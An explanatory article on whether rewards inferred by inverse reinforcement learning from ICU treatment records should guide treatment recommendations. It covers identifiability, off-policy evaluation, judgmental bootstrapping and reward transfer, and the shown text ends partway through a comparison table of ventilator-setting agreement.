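# Whether rewards inferred from clinicians should steer treatment recommendations

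## How a computer infers clinicians' goals from treatment records

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that estimate a decision-maker's goals from a record of their decisions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer expresses the goal as a numerical reward, and a computer searches for decisions that earn a high total. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the inverse problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assuming that the observed behaviour is optimal. They thought a solution could help teach a skill by demonstration or identify what a natural system maximises.

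Intensive care units log blood pressure, laboratory results and drug doses around the clock, which provides many examples of how clinicians treat patients, but the logs rarely include the reason for a dose. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, therefore inferred clinicians' aims, expressed as a numerical reward, from records of how they sedated patients and took them off ventilators. This estimate can simply describe practice. It is harder to decide whether a designer should also make it the goal of a program that recommends treatment for the next patient.

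### One patient with low blood pressure

When a patient's blood pressure drops in intensive care, clinicians can give fluid through a vein, a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure), both, or neither. Excess fluid collects in the tissues and can damage organs, and too much vasopressor can cause shock. Guidelines exist, but there is no standard treatment strategy. In *Extracting Expert's Goals by What-if Interpretable Modeling*, Chang, Adam and colleagues (2021) attribute this to the many underlying causes of low blood pressure.

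The *state* is the patient's condition at one moment, as far as the record captures it. An example is a mean arterial pressure of 58 millimetres of mercury with little urine and rising blood lactate. Researchers have to decide how finely to divide time and the patient's condition. *Inference for relative sparsity* (2023) follows the patient for three 15-minute steps, starting when mean arterial pressure falls below 60. Chang and colleagues use two-hour windows and 29 measurements that change over time. Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, sort patients' readings into 200 clusters and count each cluster as one state.

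An *action* is what clinicians do in one step. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) allows four actions: fluids, vasopressors, both, or neither. A *trajectory* is one patient's sequence of states and actions. For example, a patient might have a blood pressure of 58 and get fluids, then 61 and get fluids and a vasopressor, then 70 and get nothing. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of each action. Clinicians as a group have a policy even if nobody wrote it down, because in any state some share of them gives fluids and some share waits.

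A *reward function* assigns a number to each state or treatment step according to how desirable it is. A simple one might add 1 point for every window with pressure above 65 and subtract 2 for every window with fluid in the lungs. Bovenzi and colleagues give these two aims as an example of what IRL might find. The *long-run value* of an action, written Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s and continuing from there. An action can have a high value without an immediate reward. For example, a vasopressor may bring no reward in the next 15 minutes but still have a high value because it keeps the kidneys working overnight. Many designers also multiply later rewards by a discount factor below one so that they count for less.

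### Copying, inferring or writing the goal

A designer who wants a computer to recommend treatment can go about it in three ways.

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, copies clinicians by training a program to predict the recorded action from the patient's state, much as one would train it to label photographs. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe its main weakness as small errors that lead the program into situations the demonstrations never covered, where the errors accumulate. Behaviour cloning also doesn't identify the reason for an action. Chang and colleagues contrast a rule about acting (give vasopressors when blood pressure is low) with the goal behind it (keep blood pressure above 65). The goal still applies in a hospital that uses different treatments, where the rule is of little help.

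Alternatively, the designer can use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from the records, then search for the policy that maximises it. That policy may differ from what clinicians did. For example, if clinicians acted on an aim in four out of five cases, the optimised policy recommends acting on it in all five.

The designer can instead set clinicians' aims aside and base the reward on measured results. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, did this for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their reward is zero until the last step, then positive if the patient survives and negative otherwise. The AI Clinician, a sepsis program from 2018, used +100 and −100, according to Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*. Designers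 must still choose which results to use. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* solves the same problem with three outcome-based rewards. One uses blood pressure and urine volume at each step, another uses the estimated risk of death, and the third uses whether the patient was alive at the end of the stay.

### The noisy-choice model

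To infer clinicians' goals from their actions, IRL needs a *decision model*, an assumption about how goals lead to choices. The strictest model assumes that clinicians always take the action with the highest long-run value. Real records contradict this assumption, because clinicians treat similar patients differently. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) builds its framework around situations in which clinicians' choices diverge widely.

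The usual replacement is the noisy-choice model, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a))

Each action's probability is its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all available actions. The number β sets how closely choices follow value. At β = 0, every action is equally likely, whatever its value. As β grows, the best action gets nearly all of the probability. Chang and colleagues write the same rule with Q divided by α, which is 1/β, so a large α means noisier choices.

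In *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Gleave and Toyer (2022) interpret departures from the best action as random mistakes. This is a strong assumption on a ward, where a clinician may withhold a drug because of something seen at the bedside but not recorded, or because of a false belief about what the drug does. The model does not represent either reason separately.

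Suppose 100 patients are in nearly the same state and clinicians give a vasopressor to 80 of them. The odds of treating are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. Under the noisy-choice model, those odds equal exp(β × D), where D is the value of treating minus the value of waiting, and β is how consistently clinicians choose the option they value more. So β × D = ln 4, about 1.39. If β = 1, D is 1.39, and if β = 2, D is about 0.69. Both pairs of values predict that 80 of every 100 patients will be treated, so more records of this kind can't show which pair is correct.

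The scale of an inferred reward is therefore a convention, and the 1.39 has no unit. Comparisons within one fit are more meaningful, provided that β is the same for both groups. If clinicians treat 95 of 100 patients in some worse state, D there is ln 19, or about 2.94, at β = 1 and 1.47 at β = 2. Either value is a little over twice the earlier figure at the same β. (If they treat all 100, the estimate is infinite unless the analyst adds further assumptions.) The scale also does not affect which action ranks highest. It does matter when someone adds a consideration in other units, such as the price of a drug or a patient's dislike of it, because the weight of the inferred reward relative to the new consideration then depends on a β that nobody has measured.

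### Whole trajectories: maximum entropy IRL

The vasopressor example has a single decision. A stay in intensive care has many, and each one affects the next state. Maximum entropy IRL deals with whole trajectories. The analyst picks features that might matter, such as hours with pressure above 65 or litres of fluid, and requires the model's average for each feature to equal the average in the records. Many probability distributions over trajectories pass that test. The method takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the most evenly spread, so as to assume as little as possible beyond those averages. The result has a simple form:

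p(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Z

Here τ is a trajectory, R(τ) is its total reward, and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to one. The total reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are the inferred reward. One extra point of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

This formula holds only where an action fully determines what happens next, and a treatment doesn't fully determine what happens to a patient. Gleave and Toyer show that extending the formula to chance outcomes introduces a bias toward risk. In effect, the model assumes clinicians can choose the outcome as well as the treatment, so a dangerous treatment looks attractive because the trajectories in which it happened to work have a high reward. Maximum *causal* entropy IRL avoids this by maximizing the entropy of only the choices, given what the decision-maker could know at the time. The result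 is the noisy-choice rule at every step, with β set to 1 and a long-run value that also allows for noise in later choices.

The program starts with a guess at the weights, works out the policy that follows from them, calculates how much of each feature that policy would produce, and compares the totals with the records. If the modelled patients spend fewer hours above 65 than the real patients did, the program raises the weight on that feature. It repeats these steps until the totals roughly agree. Each round needs a forecast of how patients respond to treatment, which analysts usually have to estimate from the same records.

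Chang and colleagues applied a method derived from this one to 9,404 intensive care stays. The reward they inferred rises as mean arterial pressure passes 65 and falls beyond 100, which is close to a reward that clinicians had designed by hand for an earlier project. It is also high for a systolic pressure (the peak pressure in each heartbeat) of around 200. They regard that as an artefact of their model, and it seems unlikely to be anyone's goal for a patient.

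### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Uncertainty about scale is the mildest form of a wider problem. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward behind it, a point that goes back to the 1990s and that Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) restate. If an observer assumes that clinicians act optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any record, because every policy is then equally good. But the noisy-choice model rules out that case, because zero reward predicts an even split between treating and waiting, and the clinicians in the example split 80 to 20.

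Many different reward functions rank policies in the same order. Adding the same constant to the reward at every step changes no choice, as long as treatment doesn't affect the number of steps. A designer can also add a bonus whenever blood pressure rises past 65, subtract it whenever pressure falls below 65, and subtract it at the end of the stay if pressure is still above 65. Without discounting, every trajectory from the same starting state then has the same net bonus, so the ranking of policies doesn't change even though the individual rewards do.

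Those variations are harmless for recommending treatment, but others are not. A reward based on habit, for example, could ignore blood pressure and score each action by how often clinicians chose it, giving ln 0.8 (about −0.22) for the vasopressor and ln 0.2 (about −1.61) for waiting. The gap is 1.39, so at β = 1 this reward reproduces the 80–20 split exactly. A reward for raising blood pressure can reproduce it as well. The two agree on every patient in the records but differ when a better drug becomes available, because the habit reward has no value defined for it. Gleave and Toyer note more generally that equally well-fitting rewards may lead to different recommended actions, perhaps only in states that the demonstrations never reached.

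In real data too, predicting what clinicians do is weak evidence of having found what they want. Chang and colleagues fitted one reward made of straight lines and another made of curves, and each matched about 75% of the recorded actions. The curved reward fell as lactate rose, in line with medical opinion. The straight-line reward rose with lactate, and its policy gave only fluids, never vasopressors.

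More records of the same kind would not solve this problem, but different records might. Cao and colleagues prove that observers can narrow down the reward if they see someone pursue the same aims under two different discount factors or in sufficiently different environments. In a hospital, observers could watch clinicians whose aims stay the same treat patients who respond differently to the drugs.

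### Judging a policy that nobody has used

Researchers cannot simply test a new policy on patients, so they use off-policy evaluation to estimate from old records how it would have performed. Importance sampling, a large class of these methods, works by reweighting patients. For each step of a patient's trajectory, the analyst divides the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded action by the probability that clinicians would. The patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Patients whose care resembled the new policy count for more, and the estimate is the weighted average of all patients' total rewards.

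If the new policy recommends a single action in each state, one mismatch with the clinicians' actions sets a patient's weight to zero. If the policy has a 70% chance of matching the clinicians at each step, independent of the other steps, only about one patient in a hundred still has a matching record after 13 steps.

*Effective sample size* measures how many patients inform the estimate. Gottesman and colleagues had 3,855 sepsis patients in their test data, but on average only 25 had a weight above zero under the policy that their program had learned. Those 25 also had unusually short stays, averaging 3.7 four-hour intervals, compared with 13 for patients in general. Even a policy that always took the clinicians' most common action left only 167 patients with weights above zero. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) uses a more general formula that accounts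 for uneven weights as well as zeros. It divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. Five patients with equal weights count as five, but if four have a weight of 1 and the fifth has a weight of 16, they count as about 1.5 because the fifth largely determines the estimate.

A small effective sample can also skew an estimate in a particular direction. One estimator that Gottesman and colleagues tested ranked a policy of never treating anyone above all the others, including the clinicians' own. The only records that matched this policy belonged to patients who had received neither drug nor fluid, and those patients were at lower risk to begin with. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* that confidence intervals may not catch such faults. Their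 method identifies the observations whose removal would shift the estimate most, so that clinicians can inspect them.

Off-policy evaluation also needs a reward function. It estimates the total reward a policy would earn under that function, so it cannot show whether the function should come from clinicians' past choices or from survival.

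## Describing what clinicians do and prescribing what they should do

Decision analysts distinguish describing behaviour from prescribing it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) uses three of the field's terms. *Normative* analysis defines ideal behaviour, usually as maximising a reward function. *Descriptive* analysis compares existing behaviour with that ideal. *Prescriptive* analysis is the study of how to move real people closer to it, for example with medical guidelines.

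Prescribing what clinicians should do requires a standard and an account of how practice falls short of it. For low blood pressure, the standard might be survival with working kidneys. If the records showed that clinicians start vasopressors late, the prescription might be an earlier alarm. A program that recommends whatever maximises an inferred reward uses its description of clinicians' aims as the standard. It can detect when clinicians pursue those aims inconsistently, but not when the aims themselves are wrong.

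### Forward and inverse planners

Jarrett and colleagues start with a *forward planner*, a function that turns a situation and planning parameters into behaviour. The situation covers the conditions a patient might have, the available treatments and what tests can reveal. The parameters include the reward, the discount factor and the decision-maker's beliefs about how treatments work. The planner assigns a probability to every possible sequence of observations and actions. The noisy-choice model is one such planner. Jarrett and colleagues also allow for errors earlier, when a clinician forms a belief about the patient's condition from test results.

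An *inverse planner* works backwards from observed behaviour to the parameters that could have produced it, but behaviour alone is not enough to identify them. Clinicians who give fluids might want to raise blood pressure and believe that fluids raise it, or want to lower it and believe that fluids lower it, and the records would look the same. The analyst therefore has to impose some parameters and learn the rest. Jarrett and colleagues call the imposed parameters normative and the learned ones descriptive.

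In conventional IRL, the analyst usually assumes that clinicians have accurate knowledge and plan well, and infers only the reward. The analyst can instead specify a reward that clinicians ought to maximise and estimate how far they seem to fall short. This choice largely determines what a study can find. If clinicians regularly hold back vasopressors, an analyst who assumes their beliefs are accurate will conclude that they dislike the drug's effects, while one who has specified the reward may conclude that they overestimate its dangers.

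Running the forward planner with the learned parameters gives the closest match to clinicians' real behaviour that the model can represent. Jarrett and colleagues insist on comparing the two, because an interpretation means little if the model predicts badly. Even a good match supports only the claim that clinicians act as if they had these parameters, whatever their actual reasoning.

### An illustration from dementia care

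Jarrett and colleagues tried the method on records from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of dementia. The data covered 1,737 patients with visits every six months, at which clinicians decided whether to order a brain scan. After excluding cases without a cognitive test and cutting each patient's record off at the first skipped visit, they had 1,626 patients, with a median of three consecutive visits.

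They imposed the reward and learned three numbers about the clinicians: how flexible their decisions were, how readily they adapted their beliefs to surprising results, and how optimistic they were. The optimism number works through a formula much like the noisy-choice rule:

weight on a belief ∝ plausibility × exp(value / k)

Here a belief is one account of how the disease develops and what the tests show. Its plausibility comes from existing knowledge, and its value is how well things would turn out if it were true. A larger k makes the modelled clinician less optimistic. If two accounts are equally plausible but one has a value one point higher, the clinician puts about 73% of the weight on the higher-value account at k = 1 and about 52% at k = 10. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has no parameter like k to learn, and Jarrett and colleagues show that it can fail to tell two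 different biases apart.

The model with the three numbers predicted actions almost as accurately as the others. On a precision-recall score, where higher is better, it reached 0.77, compared with 0.78 and 0.79 for two models that learned a reward and 0.79 to 0.81 for three that predicted actions without any account of goals. The differences were not statistically significant. The measure of optimism is less well supported because it needs a neutral starting point, and Jarrett and colleagues took theirs from a model fitted to the same study's data. An "optimistic" clinician in this analysis is one whose apparent beliefs are rosier than that model's predictions, which could be wrong about the disease.

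### Four uses of an inferred reward

Researchers who want to explain practice need a reward that predicts treatment and that clinicians can understand. In *Learning "What-if" Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, Bica, Hüyük and colleagues (2020) predict the patient's measurements one step later under each possible treatment, and define the reward as a weighted sum of these predictions. A doctor with a weight of −0.7 on tumour volume and −0.3 on side effects treats more aggressively than one with the weights reversed. In a simulation with known weights, their method estimated the weights more accurately than the alternatives did.

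Bica and colleagues studied 6,631 intensive care patients who had received antibiotics. The policy matched 83.4% of recorded decisions. Body temperature had the largest weight, followed by white blood cell count. Both are signs of infection, so this ranking makes clinical sense. The explanation would fail if something missing from the records influenced both the choice of treatment and the patient's recovery, because the forecasts assume that no such factor exists.

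Auditing means comparing the inferred reward, or the policy that follows from it, with a benchmark such as a guideline, clinicians' stated goals or another hospital's practice. An audit succeeds if the differences it finds are real differences in aims or skill. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how an audit could go wrong. Doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else, but the dataset omits blood pressure. An auditor using conventional IRL might conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose badly 25% of the time, when they may have been right every time. The auditor's choice between these explanations depends on whether they trust the data or the doctors more.

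*Learning from Disagreement* (2026) proposes that a system should learn from clinicians' decisions to override its recommendations. Research on treatment optimisation, including IRL work that compares individual clinicians with the consensus, has tended to count departures from a computer's policy as clinicians' errors.

Imitating clinicians doesn't require a reward. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) bases a treatment policy on behaviour cloning. Imitation works if the copied policy is accurate for the patients it will be used on and if current practice is worth copying. Inferring a reward first can make the copy less accurate. *Interpretable Batch IRL to Extract Clinician Goals in ICU Hypotension Management* (Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez, 2020) used records of 16,502 patients and divided treatment into 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid dose. A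 policy that copied clinicians directly matched about 74% of their actions. When IRL started from this policy, the match fell to 71% with a flexible reward and 64% with one simple enough for clinicians to inspect. The case for inferring a reward therefore has to rest on something other than accurate copying, such as transfer to a hospital with different treatments.

The most ambitious use is to optimise beyond current practice. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* moves in this direction by using IRL to infer the reward, which designers of earlier sepsis programs had to write by hand. Optimisation succeeds only if patients do better where the new policy departs from what clinicians would have done. A reward that explains practice well may still not produce that improvement. In the antibiotics example, doctors respond to a fever because it suggests an infection.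 A program rewarded for lowering temperature might, if it could also prescribe paracetamol, bring down the fever and leave the infection untreated.

One precaution is to limit how far the policy can stray from clinicians' past behaviour. In *Defining admissible rewards for high-confidence policy evaluation in batch reinforcement learning*, Prasad, Engelhardt and Doshi-Velez look for reward functions whose policies perform similarly to that behaviour and can be evaluated confidently from old records. This makes an unreasonable policy less likely, but it may also exclude one that is much better than current practice.

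### The argument from behaviour to recommendation

Prescriptive use rests on an inference. It starts from the claim that clinicians act as if they maximise some reward R, and it ends with the advice to recommend whatever maximises R. The starting claim is about behaviour and the conclusion is about what someone ought to do, so the argument needs further premises to connect them:

1. The analyst has recovered R correctly.
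2. R states clinicians' aims, and not their mistakes or the constraints they worked under.
3. Those aims are the right ones for this patient.
4. Optimising R stays reliable outside recorded practice.

A recovered R can be correct even if it differs from the true reward in ways that change no decision. But the analyst must be able to rule out alternative rewards that would change a decision, such as the reward based on habit in the vasopressor example.

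The premise about aims is separate because a reward can reproduce behaviour perfectly and still reflect more than clinicians' goals. Suppose a ward has too few infusion pumps, so its clinicians often give fluids when they would rather give a vasopressor. The inferred reward may then include a penalty on vasopressors. The same penalty could arise if clinicians overestimate the drug's danger. The premise is that R contains no such penalties, or that the analyst has removed them.

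Even a perfect record of clinicians' aims would not show whether a particular patient shares them. Clinicians may put survival first when a patient would accept a higher risk of death to avoid weeks on a ventilator. The third premise is that no such mismatch exists, or at least none that would change the recommendation.

The premise about reliability concerns situations with few records. An optimised policy may give doses that clinicians rarely gave and lead to conditions that they rarely saw. Its recommendations can be sound in these situations only if R still assigns sensible values to those conditions and the forecast of how patients respond is still roughly right.

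Less ambitious uses need fewer of the four premises. Explaining practice depends mainly on recovering the reward correctly. An audit for mistakes can't start by assuming that R is free of them. Imitation needs none of the premises, but current practice must be good enough to copy.

### What researchers want the reward for

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted inferred rewards both to describe practice and to guide it. They present learning clinicians' motivations as a step toward "building robust assistive agents as well as improving care", and they expect clinicians to use the rewards to examine their own decisions. They infer rewards partly because people rarely list all their goals. An intensivist might say that a vasopressor is meant to raise blood pressure, but not mention wanting to keep the dose low. Chang and colleagues also start from the difficulty of specifying a reward in healthcare.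 Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez did not, however, try to optimise treatment beyond what clinicians already do. They warned that policies optimised from old records could be unsafe, and offered their reward as a starting point for clinicians to check.

One practising intensivist reviewed the reward. He agreed with its extremes, which favoured higher blood pressure and urine output. The cut-off for low pressure, around 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might make sense as a level to avoid, since a clinician might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. He was less convinced by the middle of the range, where the reward sometimes gave more importance to creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function, than to blood pressure, even though vasopressors and fluids do little to change creatinine directly. The order of these middle values also varied between runs of the program, while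 the extremes stayed much the same.

The review raised the intensivist's confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning, but it is better evidence for using inferred rewards to explain clinicians' decisions than to recommend treatments. Clinicians already know that very low blood pressure is bad. They are more likely to want advice on close decisions, many of which will depend on the middle values that he doubted.

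*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) is more cautious. It treats any reward function as an imperfect observation of the underlying objectives, which is a reason to draw on several sources of evidence about those objectives.

Bica and colleagues infer rewards for the purpose of "introspecting and auditing policies" in different institutions. They aim to describe behaviour, and say that doctors need not calculate anything like the weighted sums in the paper. They also see a prescriptive use, because differences in how aggressively clinicians treat a disease could help to update guidelines. For this, they would combine the inferred rewards with patients' outcomes rather than rely on the rewards alone.

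Benac and colleagues are the most firmly descriptive of the three groups and do not try to imitate clinicians. They assume that clinicians act near-optimally and ask how much unrecorded information would be needed to make their decisions look almost optimal. The method first fits one reward to all patients, then makes the smallest adjustments to each patient's reward that bring the model's choices into line with the recorded ones.

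In intensive care records of low blood pressure, the shared reward matched 63% of clinicians' actions, and the adjustments raised this to 89%. Some improvement was inevitable because the method can fit up to 120 extra numbers to each stay, although a penalty keeps most of them small. The size of the adjustments is more informative, averaging 13.7 when the program was given only the time and 5.6 when it was given every recorded measurement, as expected if the adjustments stand in for missing information. They could also stand in for clinicians' mistakes, which the method assumes do not occur. Benac and colleagues suggest using the result to check the data, and being more cautious about using the same records to evaluate or optimise a policy if a lot seems to be missing.

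## Reasons to recommend from clinicians' inferred goals

The usual argument for prescriptive use starts from the difficulty of writing a reward by hand. Clinicians weigh many aims at once, and guidelines rarely specify how much each one matters. Chadi and Mousannif, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare Applications*, add that a hand-written reward depends on the personal experience of the clinician behind it, which varies between clinicians. If clinicians already make these trade-offs when treating patients, their records may be a better source of weights than a designer's guess.

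### Weights that nobody has written down

Yu and colleagues applied this argument in their study of ventilation and sedation. A patient who stays on a ventilator too long costs the hospital more, and one who comes off too early may need the breathing tube put back. The University of Pennsylvania's hospital had precise conditions for removing the tube, such as a heart rate of at most 130 and an oxygen saturation of at least 88%, but clinicians decided from experience which conditions mattered most.

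The records came from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive care stays at one Boston hospital. Yu and colleagues began with 8,860 admissions of ventilated adults and left out patients who spent less than 24 hours on the ventilator or died in hospital. They then took the 707 admissions in which clinicians used the sedative propofol and set aside 141 of them for testing. Every ten minutes, the program chose whether the patient should be on the ventilator and which of four propofol levels to give.

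With clinicians' guidance, the researchers wrote a reward with seven terms and used IRL to find the weights. They first tried an older method that compares feature totals, but it did not converge. They attributed this partly to influences such as bed shortages, which affect how long patients stay. They then switched to a Bayesian method, which assigns higher probability to weights under which the noisy-choice rule better predicts the recorded actions. If all seven weights were equal, each would be about 0.14.

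| Term in the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Breathing rate, heart rate and blood pH in range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in those readings | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Keeping the patient off it | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it with poor oxygen-related readings | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

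Yu and colleagues conclude that doctors care most about stable vital signs and the cost of extra time on the ventilator. The conclusion about ventilator time is doubtful, because the printed formula adds that term to the reward, although the text calls it a cost. It is also hard to believe that clinicians would assign such a tiny penalty to putting a patient back on the ventilator.

The policy based on these inferred weights matched clinicians' combined decision on ventilation and sedation 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for equal weights. Three sets of random weights matched only 14% to 24% of the time, so the choice of weights does affect the policy. But the inferred and equal weights are very different and predicted clinicians' decisions about equally well, which leaves little reason to believe that clinicians use the inferred ones. Agreement on ventilation alone was 99.7%, which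 was easy to achieve because the program was given the patient's current ventilation status, which rarely changes within ten minutes.

The policy's agreement with clinicians on sedation was 44.5% for patients who came off the ventilator successfully after one intubation and 63.4% for those intubated more than once. Yu and colleagues regard the successful cases as expert care and the repeated intubations as the result of wrong decisions. By their own classification, the policy's sedation choices were closer to poor care than to expert care.

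None of these figures measures benefit to patients. The paper concludes that IRL achieved better vital signs and fewer reintubations than other programs, but its results section reports neither outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care* (Liu, See and colleagues, 2020) nevertheless lists shorter weaning times and fewer reintubations among the study's findings.

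The argument from unwritten aims is also weaker than it seems, because clinicians and researchers had already written down all seven aims and IRL supplied only their relative weights. If clinicians also cared about something outside the list, such as keeping a patient awake enough to talk to family, IRL could not have identified it and would have spread that aim's effects over the seven weights.

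### A model that is steadier than its expert

Even an imperfect set of weights might improve on the clinicians it was inferred from, because a formula always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Psychologists use the term *judgmental bootstrapping* for replacing experts with a model of their own judgements.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, tested whether a formula fitted to a clinician's judgments could be more accurate than the clinician. Each of 29 clinical psychologists had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg built a formula by finding the weights on the scores that best predicted that psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' diagnoses. He then compared the ratings and the formula's predictions with the diagnoses. The average correlation was 0.28 for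 the psychologists and 0.31 for the formulas, and 86% of the formulas beat the psychologist they came from. When he fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, 72% still beat their psychologist.

The gain is small because a formula both removes errors and loses some skill. Goldberg's equation can be put this way:

judge's accuracy = model's accuracy × consistency + skill the model misses

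*Consistency* is the correlation between a psychologist's ratings and the formula's predictions of those ratings. It averaged 0.77, and multiplying 0.31 by 0.77 gives 0.24. The psychologists regained about 0.05 through insights that a weighted sum can't express, bringing them to roughly the 0.28 Goldberg observed.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes reports a similar result from his 1971 study of graduate admissions. The admissions committee's ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings of the students, though this figure is based on only 23 students. A model of the committee reached 0.25, and a formula that gave equal weight to test scores, grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.48. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in all five sets of judgements that Dawes compared. Even random weights with the right signs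 did about as well as those models on average.

These results support using a consistent formula more than they support using the expert's weights. Dawes thinks experts are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining the information. But treatment may be a harder case. He notes that the exact weights matter little as long as the predictors don't conflict, and the aims of treatment often conflict. Giving more fluid can raise blood pressure but also fill the lungs, so a designer who weights these effects wrongly may recommend the wrong treatment.

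Consistency also doesn't correct errors that experts share. Suppose the best time to start a vasopressor is when mean arterial pressure falls to 65, but a shared false belief makes clinicians wait until 60 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The average squared error of one decision is 5² + 6², or 61. A rule based on the average of 36 independent decisions has a standard deviation of 6/√36, or 1, so its average squared error is 5² + 1², or 26. With more records, this error approaches 25 but never falls below it, because averaging doesn't remove the shared error of 5.

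Goldberg's data fit this account. Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised the correlation to 0.35, and replacing that average with a formula lowered it to 0.33. The averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a formula could remove.

The psychologists and the formulas also used the same 11 scores. But on a ward, a choice that looks inconsistent may reflect something a clinician saw but nobody recorded, and a model that treats the choice as noise would discard that information.

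The evidence on bootstrapping in medicine depends heavily on the method of analysis. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies covering 52 tasks and found that models raised the correlation with the right answer by 0.07 on average. The gain was 0.12 over novices and 0.03 over experts. In medical tasks the gain was zero, but it rose to 0.35 in a smaller set of tasks after they corrected for measurement error and similar problems. All of these studies concern judgements that researchers could compare with a known answer or an accepted standard. Researchers can't check a sequence of treatments this way, because nobody sees how the same patient would have done under different care.

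### Taking the goal to a new setting

A goal inferred from clinicians' past choices can still guide treatment when a new drug arrives, whereas a rule that copies those choices can't recommend the drug. But the program also has to predict the drug's effects, and the evidence for that must come from trials or other research because no patient in the old records received the drug.

The inferred reward must also be free of assumptions about the old setting. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call a reward *disentangled* if it leads to the same best policy as the true reward under every way the environment might respond to actions. Many rewards that explain the old records perfectly fail this test. They have the form:

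inferred reward = r(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

Here r is the true reward, γ is the discount factor, and T(s, a) is the state that followed action a in state s in the old setting. Φ can be any score for states. Suppose Φ is 1 for normal blood pressure and 0 for low, there is no discounting, and a vasopressor always brought low pressure back to normal in the old hospital. The inferred reward then adds an extra point for giving the drug to a patient with low pressure. This changes no recommendation in the old hospital, because later terms cancel the extra point. But if a patient's blood vessels don't respond to the drug, pressure stays low and nothing cancels the point, so the program can gain another one in every window by continuing a useless treatment.

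Fu and colleagues prove that a reward that explains the expert's policy avoids this problem if both it and the true reward depend only on the state, not on the action, and the environment meets a technical condition. Depending only on the state is a demanding requirement in medicine. Clinicians may want to keep a dose low for its own sake, and a reward based only on the patient's state can reflect that wish only through the dose's measured effects. A new drug might also cause a side effect that never appeared in the old records, and the inferred reward would have no reliable value for it.

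Even then, a limited number of records can mislead. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two experts who prefer the same state. Actions have no effect on the state in one expert's setting and very little in the other's. A reward with its sign reversed, which is higher in the wrong state, therefore fits both experts' behaviour almost perfectly. In a new setting where actions do control the state, a program using that reward steers towards the state the experts wanted to avoid. The medical equivalent would be trying to infer clinicians' goals from treatments that have little effect.

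Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that a reward inferred from at least two experts can transfer to any setting if the experts have the same aims, their settings differ enough, and the reward explains their behaviour closely enough. With one expert, their guarantee covers only small changes in setting. Such a reward might therefore transfer to a hospital with slightly sicker patients, but a drug that works in a new way is a much larger change. Both papers test their methods in simulations, not on patient records.

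### Recommendations close to accepted practice

A program that stays close to current practice is less likely to give dangerous advice. Its recommendations match more of the existing patient records, which gives off-policy evaluation more data. Clinicians can also check the advice against their own experience.

Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024) propose using inferred rewards in this way in *InfCTI-ImpCTI*. Their system has one module that infers clinicians' treatment intentions (InfCTI) and another that implements them (ImpCTI). InfCTI trains two neural networks together. One estimates the long-run value of each action and has to make the recorded actions probable under the noisy-choice rule. The other estimates the reward, which has to match the change in long-run value from one step to the next. ImpCTI then searches for a policy that earns a high reward, with a penalty that lowers the value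 of actions clinicians seldom took.

They applied it to ventilator settings in MIMIC-III during the first 72 hours after intubation. Every four hours, the program chose one of seven ranges for each of three settings: the volume of each breath, the oxygen concentration, and the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out. They compared it with DeepVent, an earlier program whose designers wrote its reward.

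| Setting | ImpCTI's agreement with clinicians | DeepVent's agreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Volume of each breath | 91% | 82% |
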